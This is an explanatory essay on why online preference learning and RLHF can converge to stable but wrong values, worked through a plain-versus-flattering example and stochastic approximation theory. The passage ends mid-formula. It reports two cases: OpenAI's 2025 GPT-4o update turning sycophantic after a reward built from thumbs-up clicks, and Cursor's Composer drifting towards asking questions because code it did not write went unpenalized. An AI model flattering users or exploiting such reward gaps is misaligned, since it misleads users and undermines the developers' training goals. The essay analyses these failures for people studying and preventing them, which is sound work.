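# When online preference learning settles on the wrong values as a stable equilibrium

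## What does it mean for a preference learner to settle on the wrong values?

Online preference learning uses a stream of people's judgements to estimate what they want. Each time a person compares two outputs or clicks a thumbs-up, the system adjusts its estimate a little. Chess ratings work this way, and AI companies use versions of the method to tune chatbots and coding assistants.

With enough judgements, the estimate should settle on what people actually want, and it often does. But it can also settle on a wrong value and stay there, because new judgements push it back whenever it strays. That value is a stable equilibrium in the ordinary sense, like the bottom of a bowl, but its stability doesn't make it correct.

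### Comparisons, rewards and policies

People find it hard to write down what makes an answer good and much easier to pick the better of two. So the raw material is usually a comparison: one prompt, two answers, one choice. The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

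The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a reward gap of 0, A wins 50% of the time. A gap of 1 raises that to 73.1%, and a gap of 3 to 95.3%. The better answer still sometimes loses because the model includes noise in human choices.

Developers can't list a reward for every possible answer, so they train a reward model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the scores until the predicted win probabilities match the rates at which people chose each answer.

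The policy is the rule that produces the answers, for instance the chatbot itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) joins the two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe: train a language model that can follow questions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model to score well. (RLHF is now only one stage among several in the training of a commercial model.) The optimisation carries a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

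maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses this result as a building block.

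Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the better one's reward is higher by 1. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the new policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and with β = 0.25 it does so 98% of the time. If the reward model gets the sign of the gap wrong and puts it at −1, the new policy with β = 0.25 gives the better answer only 2% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a weak penalty can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

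The timing of feedback also matters. Asghari, Chute and colleagues compared three schedules at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). With one-off feedback, which they call offline RLHF, people judge answers from the starting policy, and developers fit the reward model and then the policy to that fixed set of judgments. With repeated feedback, developers collect new judgments after each period of 400 batches of 64 choices, using answers from the latest policy. With continuous feedback, developers adjust both the reward model and the policy slightly after every batch of 64 choices.

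The continuous schedule is attractive because it requires little human effort. A version with some additions, including a method for picking informative comparisons, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match one-off training on 200,000. A simulator made those choices by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to scores from a larger reward model, so a correct set of rewards existed by construction, which is not guaranteed with real people.

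Some commercial products already train their models on continuous user feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, describes turning users' reactions to the coding model Composer into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. When the policy determines what people judge, changing the policy also changes the data it learns from. A model can then be the best fit to the data its own deployment produces (a "performatively stable" point) and still be wrong.

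### The plain-or-flattering example

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to a combination of adjustments, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

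A stripped-down version of that situation fits on one line. Someone asks for an opinion on a draft, and the system can give a plain answer or a flattering one. Let θ be the estimated reward gap in favour of plain. The true gap is 1, so people choose plain with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Each judgement Y is 1 if the person chose plain and 0 if the person chose flattering, and it changes the estimate by

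new θ = old θ + step size × (Y − σ(θ)).

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual vote and the current estimate's prediction. If θ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the prediction is 0.5. A vote for plain then raises the estimate to 0.05, and a vote for flattering lowers it to −0.05. Plain wins more often, so the estimate rises by about 0.023 per judgement on average.

The rule in this small example is the Elo system from chess, in which the winner's rating rises in proportion to how unlikely the win was. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) describe this rule and prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the time average of a capped version of the ratings is close to the true ratings, given suitable step sizes and enough games. *CoArena* (2026) applies the same rule live to rate AI agents from human votes on head-to-head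 contests. Its step size shrinks towards a quarter of its initial value as an agent's contests accumulate.

### Fixed points, stability and basins

Averaging over the possible judgements at a given θ leaves a push of 0.731 − σ(θ), still to be multiplied by the step size. This average direction, as a function of the current estimate, is the mean field. It fits on a drawn line:

```
θ              -1        0         1         2         3
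average push  +0.46    +0.23       0       -0.15     -0.22
              --->------>----------●---------<---------<---
```

A fixed point is a value at which the average update is zero, here θ = 1. Single judgements still move the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, a vote for plain adds 0.027 and a vote for flattering subtracts 0.073, but plain votes are about 2.7 times as common, so the two cancel on average. The fixed point is also stable, because the arrows on both sides point towards it and the average updates undo a small disturbance. Stochastic approximation, the theory of such noisy updates, makes this argument rigorous by replacing the updates with a differential equation that follows the arrows.

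As long as people choose plain 73.1% of the time whatever the learner does, there can be only one fixed point, since σ(θ) rises steadily and crosses 0.731 once. But suppose that the choices themselves depended on θ, say because people grew used to whatever the system served them. The line might then look like this:

```
θ              -2       -1         0         1         2
              --->-------●----<----○---->----●----<-----
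```

Now there are three fixed points, at −1, 0 and 1. The average update at 0 is zero, but that point is unstable because any small deviation from it grows on average. The points at −1 and 1 are stable, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting values from which the average updates lead to it. The basin of −1 is all values below 0, and the basin of 1 is all values above 0. Two otherwise identical learners that start at −0.1 and 0.1 would, on average, end up with opposite values for flattery.

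The point at −1 is a spurious fixed point, meaning that it is stable but does not represent the true preferences. For the average push to be zero there, people must choose plain only 26.9% of the time when the estimate is −1, which is exactly what the learner predicts. Comparing its predictions with the incoming votes would therefore not reveal the error.

### What "true preferences" can mean

In the example, the true preference is a number that someone wrote down in advance. More generally, "true preference" here means the rewards that would generate people's choices if nothing distorted them. Even without distortion, choices don't fully determine these rewards. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so rewards of 1 and 0 are indistinguishable from rewards of 101 and 100. Cen and colleagues add that the constant can differ from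 prompt to prompt. This doesn't change θ, which is a gap, or the optimal policy, which depends only on gaps between answers to the same prompt. A learner can therefore be wrong only about differences between rewards, not about their absolute level.

Disagreement between people causes more trouble. Plain answers could get 73.1% of the votes because everyone mildly prefers them and sometimes picks flattery by mistake, or because 73.1% of people always want plain answers and the rest always want flattery. The votes look the same, so the learner settles at θ = 1 in both cases, although no one in the divided population has a gap of 1.

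With three answers, even the ranking depends on how the votes are combined, a choice that few people notice making. Suppose we add a mild answer, plain but kindly put, and 55% of people rank the answers plain, mild, flattering, while 45% rank them mild, flattering, plain. A majority prefers plain to each of the others, yet a Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs ranks mild first. Halpern and colleagues present the theorem behind this: with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model, the fit ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability of winning against a randomly drawn rival. Mild wins 72.5% of its contests with the other two, plain 55% and flattering 22.5%. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, which changes the rule to one that counts majority victories and ranks plain first again. The data can't determine which is the population's "true"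 ranking, since each procedure correctly summarises the same people's preferences by its own criterion.

People's preferences also change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If the assistant has soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, she may be content with an outcome that would have horrified her before. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. All eight definitions of alignment they compared either risked undesirable influence on the person or were too cautious to be practical.

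The question also arises over much shorter periods. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially explained the episode by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user's immediate click can differ from their verdict a month later, and someone has to decide which of them θ should track.

Some writers reject preferences as the target of alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences, so a system that satisfies them may have shaped them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. If these writers are right, there may be no correct set of preferences for a learner to miss. I think the literature shows that the narrow definition is still useful, because it isolates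 cases where a learner misses a target that everyone agrees exists.

### Five outcomes that look alike

An estimate that sits at the wrong value on a given day may be in any of five situations.

- Slow learning: the arrows lead to the right place and the estimate has not arrived yet. With a step size of 0.01, the average path from 0 reaches about 0.2 after 100 judgements and about 0.9 after 1,000.
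- One displaced fixed point: every start leads to the same wrong value, so if haste cut the share choosing plain to 60%, the estimate would settle around 0.41. More data does not cure this, and Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, found a similar constant extra error in RLHF when the true reward lies outside the class of functions the reward model can represent.
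- Several stable fixed points: the starting value, and luck in the early judgements, decide whether the learner ends up right or wrong. A restart from elsewhere can change the result, which it cannot do when there is only one displaced point.
- Learning that stops: the estimate halts where the average push is not zero, because the steps shrank too fast or useful comparisons ceased to arrive. Step sizes of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to only 0.2, so an estimate that starts at 0 can never reach 1.
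- Cycles: the average updates approach a closed loop, called a limit cycle, and follow it without end. This takes at least two quantities that act on each other, such as a reward estimate and a policy, because on a single line the path would have to return through values where the arrow points the other way.

These cases are harder to tell apart on a chart than the list suggests. At Cursor, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and training pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues report that this incentive never reversed and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had not changed the reward. The incentive pushed the rate down from every level, so the rate could have settled only near the bottom of its range. But the team wanted fewer over-eager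 edits and more questions about ambiguous requests, so the early part of the fall could have looked like slow progress towards a better rate. The GPT-4o episode is even harder to classify because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and nobody observed where further training on the same signals would have led.

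## How do noisy updates become a differential equation, and where can they end?

A chart of past estimates can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the average updates would do next. The mean field gives the average update at each estimate. But using it to predict where learning ends requires a proof that the estimate will end up where the mean field leads, despite the noise from individual votes. Mathematicians have been proving such results since 1951.

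### The Robbins-Monro scheme

Suppose an experimenter can set a dial to any level x and observe a noisy response. The average response M(x) rises with x. The experimenter doesn't know the function M and wants to find the level at which it equals a target α. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proposed taking one response y at the current level and then moving the dial:

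x_(n+1) = x_n + a_n × (α − y_n),

where a_n is the step size. A response above the target lowers the dial, and a response below it raises the dial. One of their applications had only yes-or-no data, as in drug tests where each subject either responds to a dose or doesn't. The rule then finds the dose to which a chosen fraction of subjects respond. It needs no formula for how sensitivity varies between subjects, only that the fraction responding is rising at that dose.

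The preference learner in the plain-or-flattering example is a case of this scheme. The dial is the estimate θ, the response is the prediction minus the vote, σ(θ) − Y, and the target is 0. The average response is σ(θ) − σ(1), which never decreases as θ increases and crosses zero at θ = 1 with a slope of 0.197. Each response lies between −1 and 1. Robbins and Monro's theorem requires these properties, along with step sizes that add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The expected squared distance between θ and 1 then tends to zero from any starting value.

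Their proof follows that squared distance from one vote to the next. On average, a vote with step size a changes it by

−2a × (θ − 1) × (σ(θ) − σ(1)) + a² × (average of (Y − σ(θ))²).

The term with the minus sign is the pull towards 1. It never increases the squared distance, because θ − 1 and σ(θ) − σ(1) always have the same sign. The term with a² is the increase due to noise. At θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the pull removes 0.046 and the noise adds 0.0025. At θ = 0.95, the pull removes only 0.0001 and the noise adds 0.002, so the steps have to shrink for the estimate to get any closer. Since the squared steps have a finite sum, the noise can add only a finite amount in total. The squared distance can't fall below zero, so the pull can remove only a finite amount too. But the steps add up to infinity, so the estimate can't stay away from 1, because the pull would then remove an infinite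 amount.

This argument works only when the average update always moves the estimate towards the answer. With stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, every estimate between −1 and 0 moves away from 1 on average, so the argument fails.

### From single votes to a smooth path

In 1970 Lennart Ljung, a new doctoral student in Lund, was simulating classifiers that learn without a teacher. Some runs converged, others diverged, and it was unclear why. Ljung (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the outcome depended on how a certain function changed sign around the expected convergence point. In present terms that function is the mean field, which in the plain-or-flattering example changes from positive to negative at θ = 1. Ljung generalised this observation into a method that replaces the noisy updates with a differential equation.

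The method starts by taking each update apart. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, write it as

θ_(n+1) = θ_n + a_n × [h(θ_n) + U_n + b_n].

Here h is the mean field, U_n is noise that averages zero given the past, and b_n is systematic error, which averaging does not remove. In the example, h(θ) = σ(1) − σ(θ), and the noise is Y − σ(1), which equals 0.269 for a plain vote and −0.731 for a flattering one. The systematic error is zero, but it would not be if the system computed its prediction from the estimate as it stood five votes earlier. The prediction could then be off by at most about 1.25 step sizes, because each vote moves the estimate by less than one step size and the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. That error fades as the steps shrink. A persistent error, such as a constant tilt in the votes, belongs in h, where it can move the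 fixed point.

The next move is to change the clock. Instead of counting votes, let time be the sum of the step sizes so far:

t_n = a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n.

Each update moves the estimate by a_n × h(θ) on average and advances this clock by a_n, so the average speed is h(θ) whatever the step size. With steps of 1/n, votes 100 to 272 span one unit of time, as do votes 10,000 to about 27,200. Later units contain many more votes, each with a smaller effect.

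The noise therefore averages out. Over any stretch of votes, it adds up to the sum of a_k × U_k. Because the votes are independent, the variance of that total is the sum of 0.197 × a_k². Its standard deviation is 0.035 over the unit of time that starts at vote 100, and 0.0035 over the one that starts at vote 10,000. An estimate at 0 would drift upwards by about 0.2 over the same unit of time. By Kolmogorov's inequality, a standard bound on the largest value a running sum reaches, the chance that the noise accumulated after vote 10,000 ever exceeds 0.1 is at most 0.2%.

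Without the noise, what remains is a series of short moves along the arrows. This is how a computer solves the differential equation

dθ/dt = h(θ)

by Euler's method, an interpretation that Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, gives in the heuristic version of the argument. One danger remains. A slightly displaced estimate gets a slightly different push, so a small gap between the estimate and the solution could widen. The slope of h limits how fast. In the example the slope never exceeds 1/4 in size, so over one unit of time a gap can grow by a factor of at most e^0.25, or 1.28. If the disturbances tend to zero, the gap over the whole stretch does too.

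Hsieh and colleagues state the conclusion in a form due to Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch. Pick any length of time T, start the differential equation at the estimate's current value, and measure the largest gap between the two paths over the next T units. With probability one, this gap tends to zero as time passes. Their conditions are:

- The mean field has a bounded slope.
- The steps tend to zero but add up to infinity.
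- The systematic error tends to zero, and its sum weighted by the step sizes is finite.
- The squared steps, weighted by the size of the noise and the systematic error, have a finite sum.

The estimate must also stay within bounds. Ljung pointed out that corrections that grow too quickly with the size of the estimate can push it further away each time, even with shrinking steps. Engineers often prevent this by moving the estimate back whenever it leaves a permitted range. Ljung warned against choosing that range arbitrarily, because the estimate may get stuck at the border if solutions of the differential equation cross it on the way out. A system that capped θ at 0.5, for example, would settle at the cap and permanently underrate plain answers, even though the votes and the update rule were sound.

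### The possible end states

The tracking result compares the estimate's path with a solution of the differential equation over one stretch of time, then starts a new comparison from the estimate's current position. The estimate therefore need not follow a single solution forever. Small remaining disturbances can move it to a neighbouring solution, and over unlimited time this might happen many times.

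*Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) describes where the estimate can end up. If the estimate stays bounded, then with probability one, all the values it keeps returning arbitrarily close to form an "internally chain-transitive" set of the differential equation. Solutions that start in such a set never leave it. Any point in the set can also be reached from any other, without leaving the set, by following the equation for long stretches with a small jump between one stretch and the next, however small the jumps are required to be.

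A single fixed point meets this definition, and so does a closed loop. A less obvious example is a circle where the arrows all point clockwise but shrink to zero at one point. Every solution on the circle approaches that point and never passes it. But a tiny jump past the point begins another lap, so the whole circle is chain-transitive. A noisy estimate could in principle go round forever, even though no solution of the equation does.

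There are far fewer possibilities on a line. In the earlier example with fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, the interval from −1 to 1 is not chain-transitive, because a solution that starts at 0.5 approaches 1, and the flow reverses any small jump back towards 0. The only chain-transitive sets are the individual fixed points. A bounded estimate of a single number must therefore converge to a fixed point if the fixed points are separate.

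With two or more numbers, loops become possible, and Hsieh and colleagues construct some for pairs of models trained against each other. Loops can't occur when h points straight downhill on some smooth landscape. Hsieh and colleagues note that the chain-transitive sets are then connected sets of points where the slope is zero.

Benaïm credits the differential-equation method to Ljung and to Harold Kushner and Dean Clark, who published a book on it in 1978. Borkar's *Stochastic Approximation* also takes this dynamical-systems view. The basic theory requires a mean field without jumps, which some preference learners lack. For example, if a system shows people only the answer that currently scores higher, its data change abruptly when two scores cross. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) extended the limit theorem to equations that allow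 a set of directions at each point, which can cover such jumps.

### Which end states actually occur

An attractor is a set, such as a stable fixed point or a limit cycle, that draws in every solution starting close enough to it. If the estimate has some chance of entering an attractor's basin at arbitrarily late times, it has a positive probability of converging to that attractor, because late noise is weak. Once the estimate is well inside the basin, the average updates carry it towards the attractor, and the remaining noise is unlikely to push it out. Hsieh and colleagues prove a local version, in which an estimate that starts near enough to an attractor converges to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small enough.

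This applies to wrong attractors as much as to right ones. In the example with three fixed points, suppose the estimate is at the spurious value −1 after 100 votes, with steps of 1/n. To reach the basin of the correct value, it must rise from −1 to 0. The average update pushes it back toward −1, so noise has to supply the whole distance. A yes-or-no vote has a variance of at most 1/4, so the combined noise from all later votes has a variance of at most 0.0025. By Kolmogorov's inequality, the chance of escape is at most about 1%, falling to about 0.1% if the estimate is still at −1 after 1,000 votes.

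As long as every vote has some chance of going either way, the learner can enter the wrong basin from any starting point. A long enough run of votes for flattery can carry the estimate below 0, because the remaining step sizes always add up to infinity. A learner that starts at 0.9 can therefore finish at −1, although this may be very unlikely.

Ljung analysed a learner with this defect. It sorts incoming numbers into two classes, with a cut-off halfway between the classes' running averages. It uses the current cut-off to assign each new number to a class, then updates that class's average. It never receives correct labels. The data form two separate humps centred on −2 and 2, so the correct cut-off is 0.

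When the humps were the same size, numerical solutions of the differential equation all led to the correct averages. When 99% of the data came from the left hump and 1% were outliers from the right, the correct averages remained stable, but a second stable point appeared, with averages of about −2.3 and −1.4. Its cut-off runs through the left hump and classifies 39% of ordinary values as outliers. Solving the equation from many starting points showed directly that some led to these wrong averages. Ljung's simulations reached them only after several attempts, and Ljung remarked that someone relying on the simulations alone might have been tempted to conclude that the classifier always learned the right cut-off.

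In the three-point example, the estimate will not settle at 0, because 0 is an unstable fixed point. *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* (Pemantle, 1990) proved that the probability of converging to an unstable point is zero when steps shrink in proportion to 1/n, the mean field is smooth and the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". Noise keeps displacing the estimate near such a point, and the average updates magnify any displacement in an unstable direction. Hsieh and colleagues extend the result to unstable loops and other unstable sets, provided the noise is bounded and keeps pushing by some minimum average amount in every direction.

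The condition on the noise does not always hold. For example, two units in a neural network that start with identical weights and occupy equivalent places in it receive identical updates. The noise in the data affects both equally, so they stay identical even if the slightest difference between them would grow. This problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no votes on a single reward gap, because each vote moves the estimate up or down.

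Ljung used instability mainly to prove that algorithms fail. Designers usually make sure that the correct value is a fixed point of their update rule. If that fixed point is unstable and the noise pushes in every direction, the learner will almost surely never converge to it, however much data of the same kind it gets. For a preference learner, then, the updates must average to zero at the true preferences, and the average updates nearby must lead back to them.

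### A case where learning always succeeds

In the original plain-or-flattering example, people choose plain 73.1% of the time whatever the system does. The differential equation is

dθ/dt = σ(1) − σ(θ),

and its only fixed point is θ = 1. To prove that every solution ends there, it helps to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every solution until the solution comes to rest, like the height of a ball rolling down the side of a bowl. The likelihood provides one. The average negative log-likelihood of a vote is

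L(θ) = −σ(1) × ln σ(θ) − (1 − σ(1)) × ln(1 − σ(θ)).

L measures how badly the estimate θ predicts the votes. Its value is 1.044 at θ = −1, 0.693 at 0, 0.582 at 1 and 0.855 at 3. The slope of L is σ(θ) − σ(1), which equals −h(θ), so L changes at the rate −h(θ)² along a solution. This rate is negative everywhere except at θ = 1, where it is zero. The update rule is a noisy version of the same descent, since Y − σ(θ) is the slope of the log-likelihood of one vote.

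The estimate also stays bounded. Hsieh and colleagues show that this holds, under their conditions on steps and noise, if the mean field does not point outwards at large values. Here it points towards 1 from both sides. The only chain-transitive set is the point θ = 1, so the estimate converges to the true gap with probability one from any start. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, though. A solution that starts at 0 needs about 10.9 units of time to reach 0.9, and steps of 1/n add up to that much time only after roughly 30,000 votes.

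With a single gap the model is bound to be correct, since some value of θ matches any share of votes strictly between 0 and 1. With many answers, correctness becomes a real assumption. Suppose that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness, with true weights w*. Let x be the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison. People choose the first answer with probability σ(w*·x), where w*·x is the true reward gap, and the learner updates its weights by

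new w = w + a × (Y − σ(w·x)) × x.

The mean field is the average of [σ(w*·x) − σ(w·x)] × x over the comparisons that people see. It is again the uphill direction of the average log-likelihood, which is concave (it never curves upwards) and so has no lower peaks where a learner could get stuck.

It could still have a flat ridge. To see when, consider how quickly the squared distance from w to w* changes along a solution. The rate is

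−2 × average of [σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)] × [w·x − w*·x].

The two brackets always have the same sign, so the distance never grows. It stops shrinking only when w gives the right reward gap for every pair that people compare, so those gaps are right at every fixed point. The weights are guaranteed to be right too only if the comparisons vary in enough directions. For example, if no answer in the data is more polite than its rival, the votes carry no information about the weight on politeness.

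Nika and colleagues measure this coverage with the covariance matrix of the feature differences x. If that matrix is invertible, the true weights are the only fixed point. For one-off training with a correct linear reward, they show that the shortfall in the policy caused by errors in the reward estimate shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of reward features and n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the shortfall.

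If every answer has its own separate reward, the coverage condition is that the comparisons must link all the answers. Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have true rewards 1, 0, 3 and 2, and people compare only A with B and C with D. A learner that starts with all rewards at zero ends at 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. It gets the gap within each compared pair right, but it puts A ahead of D by 1 when D is really ahead by 1. More votes on the same two pairs can't correct this.

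Adding comparisons of B with C lets the learner find the gap between A and D without anyone comparing them directly, because that gap is the sum of the gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and D. If only one comparison in a hundred is between B and C, the learner still finds the gap, but slowly. Answers to different prompts don't need to be linked, because the policy never chooses between them.

The proof rests on several assumptions, and a preference learner in use can violate any of them:

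- **The step sizes add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number.** Steps that shrink too fast strand the estimate, and steps that stay constant leave it moving around.
- **Errors in the votes average to zero.** A constant bias changes the mean field and can move the fixed point away from the true preferences.
- **People's choices don't depend on the current estimate.** If what the system shows people changes what they choose, extra stable fixed points can appear.
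- **Comparisons keep linking all the answers.** A system that stops showing an answer may never correct a mistake about it, even with a correct model and unbiased votes.
- **The comparisons come from a fixed source, and one setting of the model fits them all.** A reward model that can't fit everything makes different errors on different data, and its own policy may supply the data on which it trains next.
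- **The log-likelihood is concave in the parameters.** Neural networks generally don't have this property, so a learner may meet several separate valleys.
- **A Lyapunov function exists.** When a reward model and a policy keep adjusting to each other, there may be no single quantity that always falls, and the pair can go round in a cycle.

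## How do step sizes and noise decide where learning ends?

The proof that the plain-or-flattering learner reaches the true gap assumes that the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number. Systems in use rarely meet both conditions. Some shrink their steps on a schedule and then stop, and many never shrink them.

### Steps that shrink too fast or too slowly

Suppose the estimate starts at −2 and the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Each vote moves the estimate by less than its step size, so it can never rise above −1. On average it stops near −1.4. The average push there is still about +0.53, so this isn't a fixed point. The learner predicts that 20% of people will choose plain, while 73% do, but its steps have become too small to correct the difference. Unlike a spurious fixed point, this kind of error is easy to detect by comparing predictions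 with votes.

Step sizes that add up to infinity can still be too small for a finite run. With steps of 1/n, the average path takes roughly 30,000 votes to reach 0.9 if it starts at 0, but nearly 4 million if it starts at −2.

Requiring the squared steps to have a finite sum limits the total noise. Constant steps violate this condition, so single votes keep moving the estimate noticeably, even after a million votes. But the condition is stricter than necessary. *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (Lauand and Meyn, 2024) proves convergence with probability one for steps proportional to n^(−ρ), for every ρ between 0 and 1, although the squared steps have an infinite sum when ρ is 1/2 or less. The theorem assumes a single stable equilibrium and a pull towards it that keeps growing with distance.

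Convergence fails if the steps shrink much more slowly, for example as 0.1/ln n. The estimate then stays closer and closer to 1 most of the time, but there are so many chances for it to stray that deviations of about 0.3 keep recurring forever, though less and less often.

### The constant in a/n

Steps of a/n meet both classical conditions for any positive a, yet the choice of a can make the difference between quick learning and hopelessly slow learning. Let e be the error θ − 1. Near the true value the average push is −0.197 × e, so vote n changes the error to

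new e = (1 − 0.197a/n) × e + (a/n) × noise.

Write c for 0.197a. Multiplying the brackets together shows that an error present at vote k has shrunk by a factor of about (k/n)^c by vote n. The noise in each vote has variance 0.197, so the accumulated noise has variance

0.197 × a² × n^(−2c) × (sum of k^(2c−2) for k from 1 to n).

If 2c is greater than 1, the sum grows in proportion to n^(2c−1). The variance then falls as 1/n and the typical error as 1/√n, the usual rate in statistics. If 2c is less than 1, the sum stays finite. The first few votes then dominate the error, which falls only as n^(−c). The usual rate therefore requires 0.197a to be above 1/2, or a above about 2.54.

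Halving the error takes about 34 times as many votes with a = 1, about 6 times as many with a = 2, and 4 times as many with any a above 2.54. Lauand and Meyn recall that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, originally used 1/n steps, and that researchers later found it converged poorly unless the constant was large enough.

The right constant a depends on the true gap, which the designer doesn't know in advance. If the true gap were 3, the slope of σ there would be only 0.045, and a would have to exceed 11. A common remedy is to shrink the steps more slowly, with ρ between 1/2 and 1, and report the average of the estimates made after an initial period. This method, called Polyak-Ruppert averaging, achieves the 1/√n rate with the smallest possible constant factor, and the designer doesn't need to know the slope.

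### Constant steps

Machine learning mostly uses constant steps, as Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, point out. The estimate then never converges. It hovers around the fixed point, and the same linear approximation gives the width of the hovering. In the long run, the variance V removed by the pull must equal the variance added by the noise:

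2 × 0.197 × a × V ≈ 0.197 × a², so V ≈ a/2.

With a step size of a = 0.1, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.22. About 95% of the time the estimate lies between 0.55 and 1.45, so the predicted share for plain ranges from 63% to 81%, while the true share stays at 73%. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, but a small error then takes about 500 votes, rather than about 50, to shrink by two-thirds.

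Elo ratings behave this way. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti note that the Elo rule is stochastic gradient descent (noisy descent of a loss function) with a fixed step size on the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Cortez and Tossounian (2024) prove in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* that the ratings settle exponentially fast into a single long-run distribution, whatever their starting values. For small steps, the ratings' average distance from the true skills is at most proportional to the square root of the step size. In chess, a player can gain or lose at most 10 to 40 points per game, which corresponds to step sizes of roughly 0.06 to 0.23 on the scale used here.

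Cortez and Tossounian also point out that the ratings are biased, even though every game follows the model. The plain-or-flattering learner shows why. Over a long run, the total of vote minus prediction can't keep growing, or the estimate would grow without limit, so the predictions must average exactly 73.1%. But σ is flatter above 1 than below it, so an upward swing in the estimate changes the prediction less than an equal downward swing. To keep the predictions at the right average, the estimate must be slightly too high on average. The excess is about 0.116 × a, or 0.012 at a step size of 0.1.

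The bias of 0.012 is small next to a standard deviation of 0.22, but averaging the estimates removes the random swings and leaves the bias. After about 38,000 votes, the random error in the average has also fallen to 0.012, and from then on the bias is the larger error.

### Votes that come in runs

So far the votes have been independent. Real votes often aren't, because one person may judge ten answers in a row, or people in one country may be awake while others sleep. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize*, work out what this does to a learner whose data have a memory that fades over time. In the long run,

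average estimate − true value ≈ a × (b_n + b_m + b_c),

with a remainder of order (aτ)^(3/2), where τ is roughly the number of votes it takes for the memory to fade. Their conditions include a pull that strengthens with distance, which a small penalty on large weights provides in logistic models.

- **b_n, nonlinearity:** the curvature of the mean field multiplied by the variance of the noise. This is the 0.116 from the example.
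- **b_m, memory:** a term that arises when some data call for stronger corrections than others and also tend to follow errors in a particular direction. The estimate is then off in that direction just when the corrections are strongest. In the example it is zero, because the correction for an error in θ is equally strong whichever way the person votes.
- **b_c, the compound of the two:** the curvature multiplied by the extra variance due to correlation. Errors in a run add up instead of cancelling, so the estimate swings more widely and the curvature turns the wider swings into more bias.

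Suppose half of all votes repeat the previous vote. Plain still gets 73.1% of the votes, but the hovering has three times the variance, and its standard deviation at a step size of 0.1 rises to about 0.39. The compound term is then twice b_n, so the bias also triples, to about 0.035.

Huo and colleagues ran logistic regression for 10 million steps on inputs that were strongly correlated over time. The bias was roughly proportional to the step size, as predicted. Correlated inputs did not necessarily give a larger bias than independent ones, which they explain by terms of opposite sign that cancel. A simpler explanation also applies to this experiment. They drew each outcome independently given the input, so past errors at the true weights were unrelated to the present input, which makes b_m and b_c almost zero. For a preference learner, this means that the harm comes from runs of votes that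 err in the same direction, such as ten votes from someone with unusual tastes, and that a run of questions on one topic does little harm by itself.

Richardson-Romberg extrapolation removes the leading bias. Run two learners on the same votes, one with step size a and one with 2a. Average each learner's estimates after an initial period, then compute

2 × (average with step a) − (average with step 2a).

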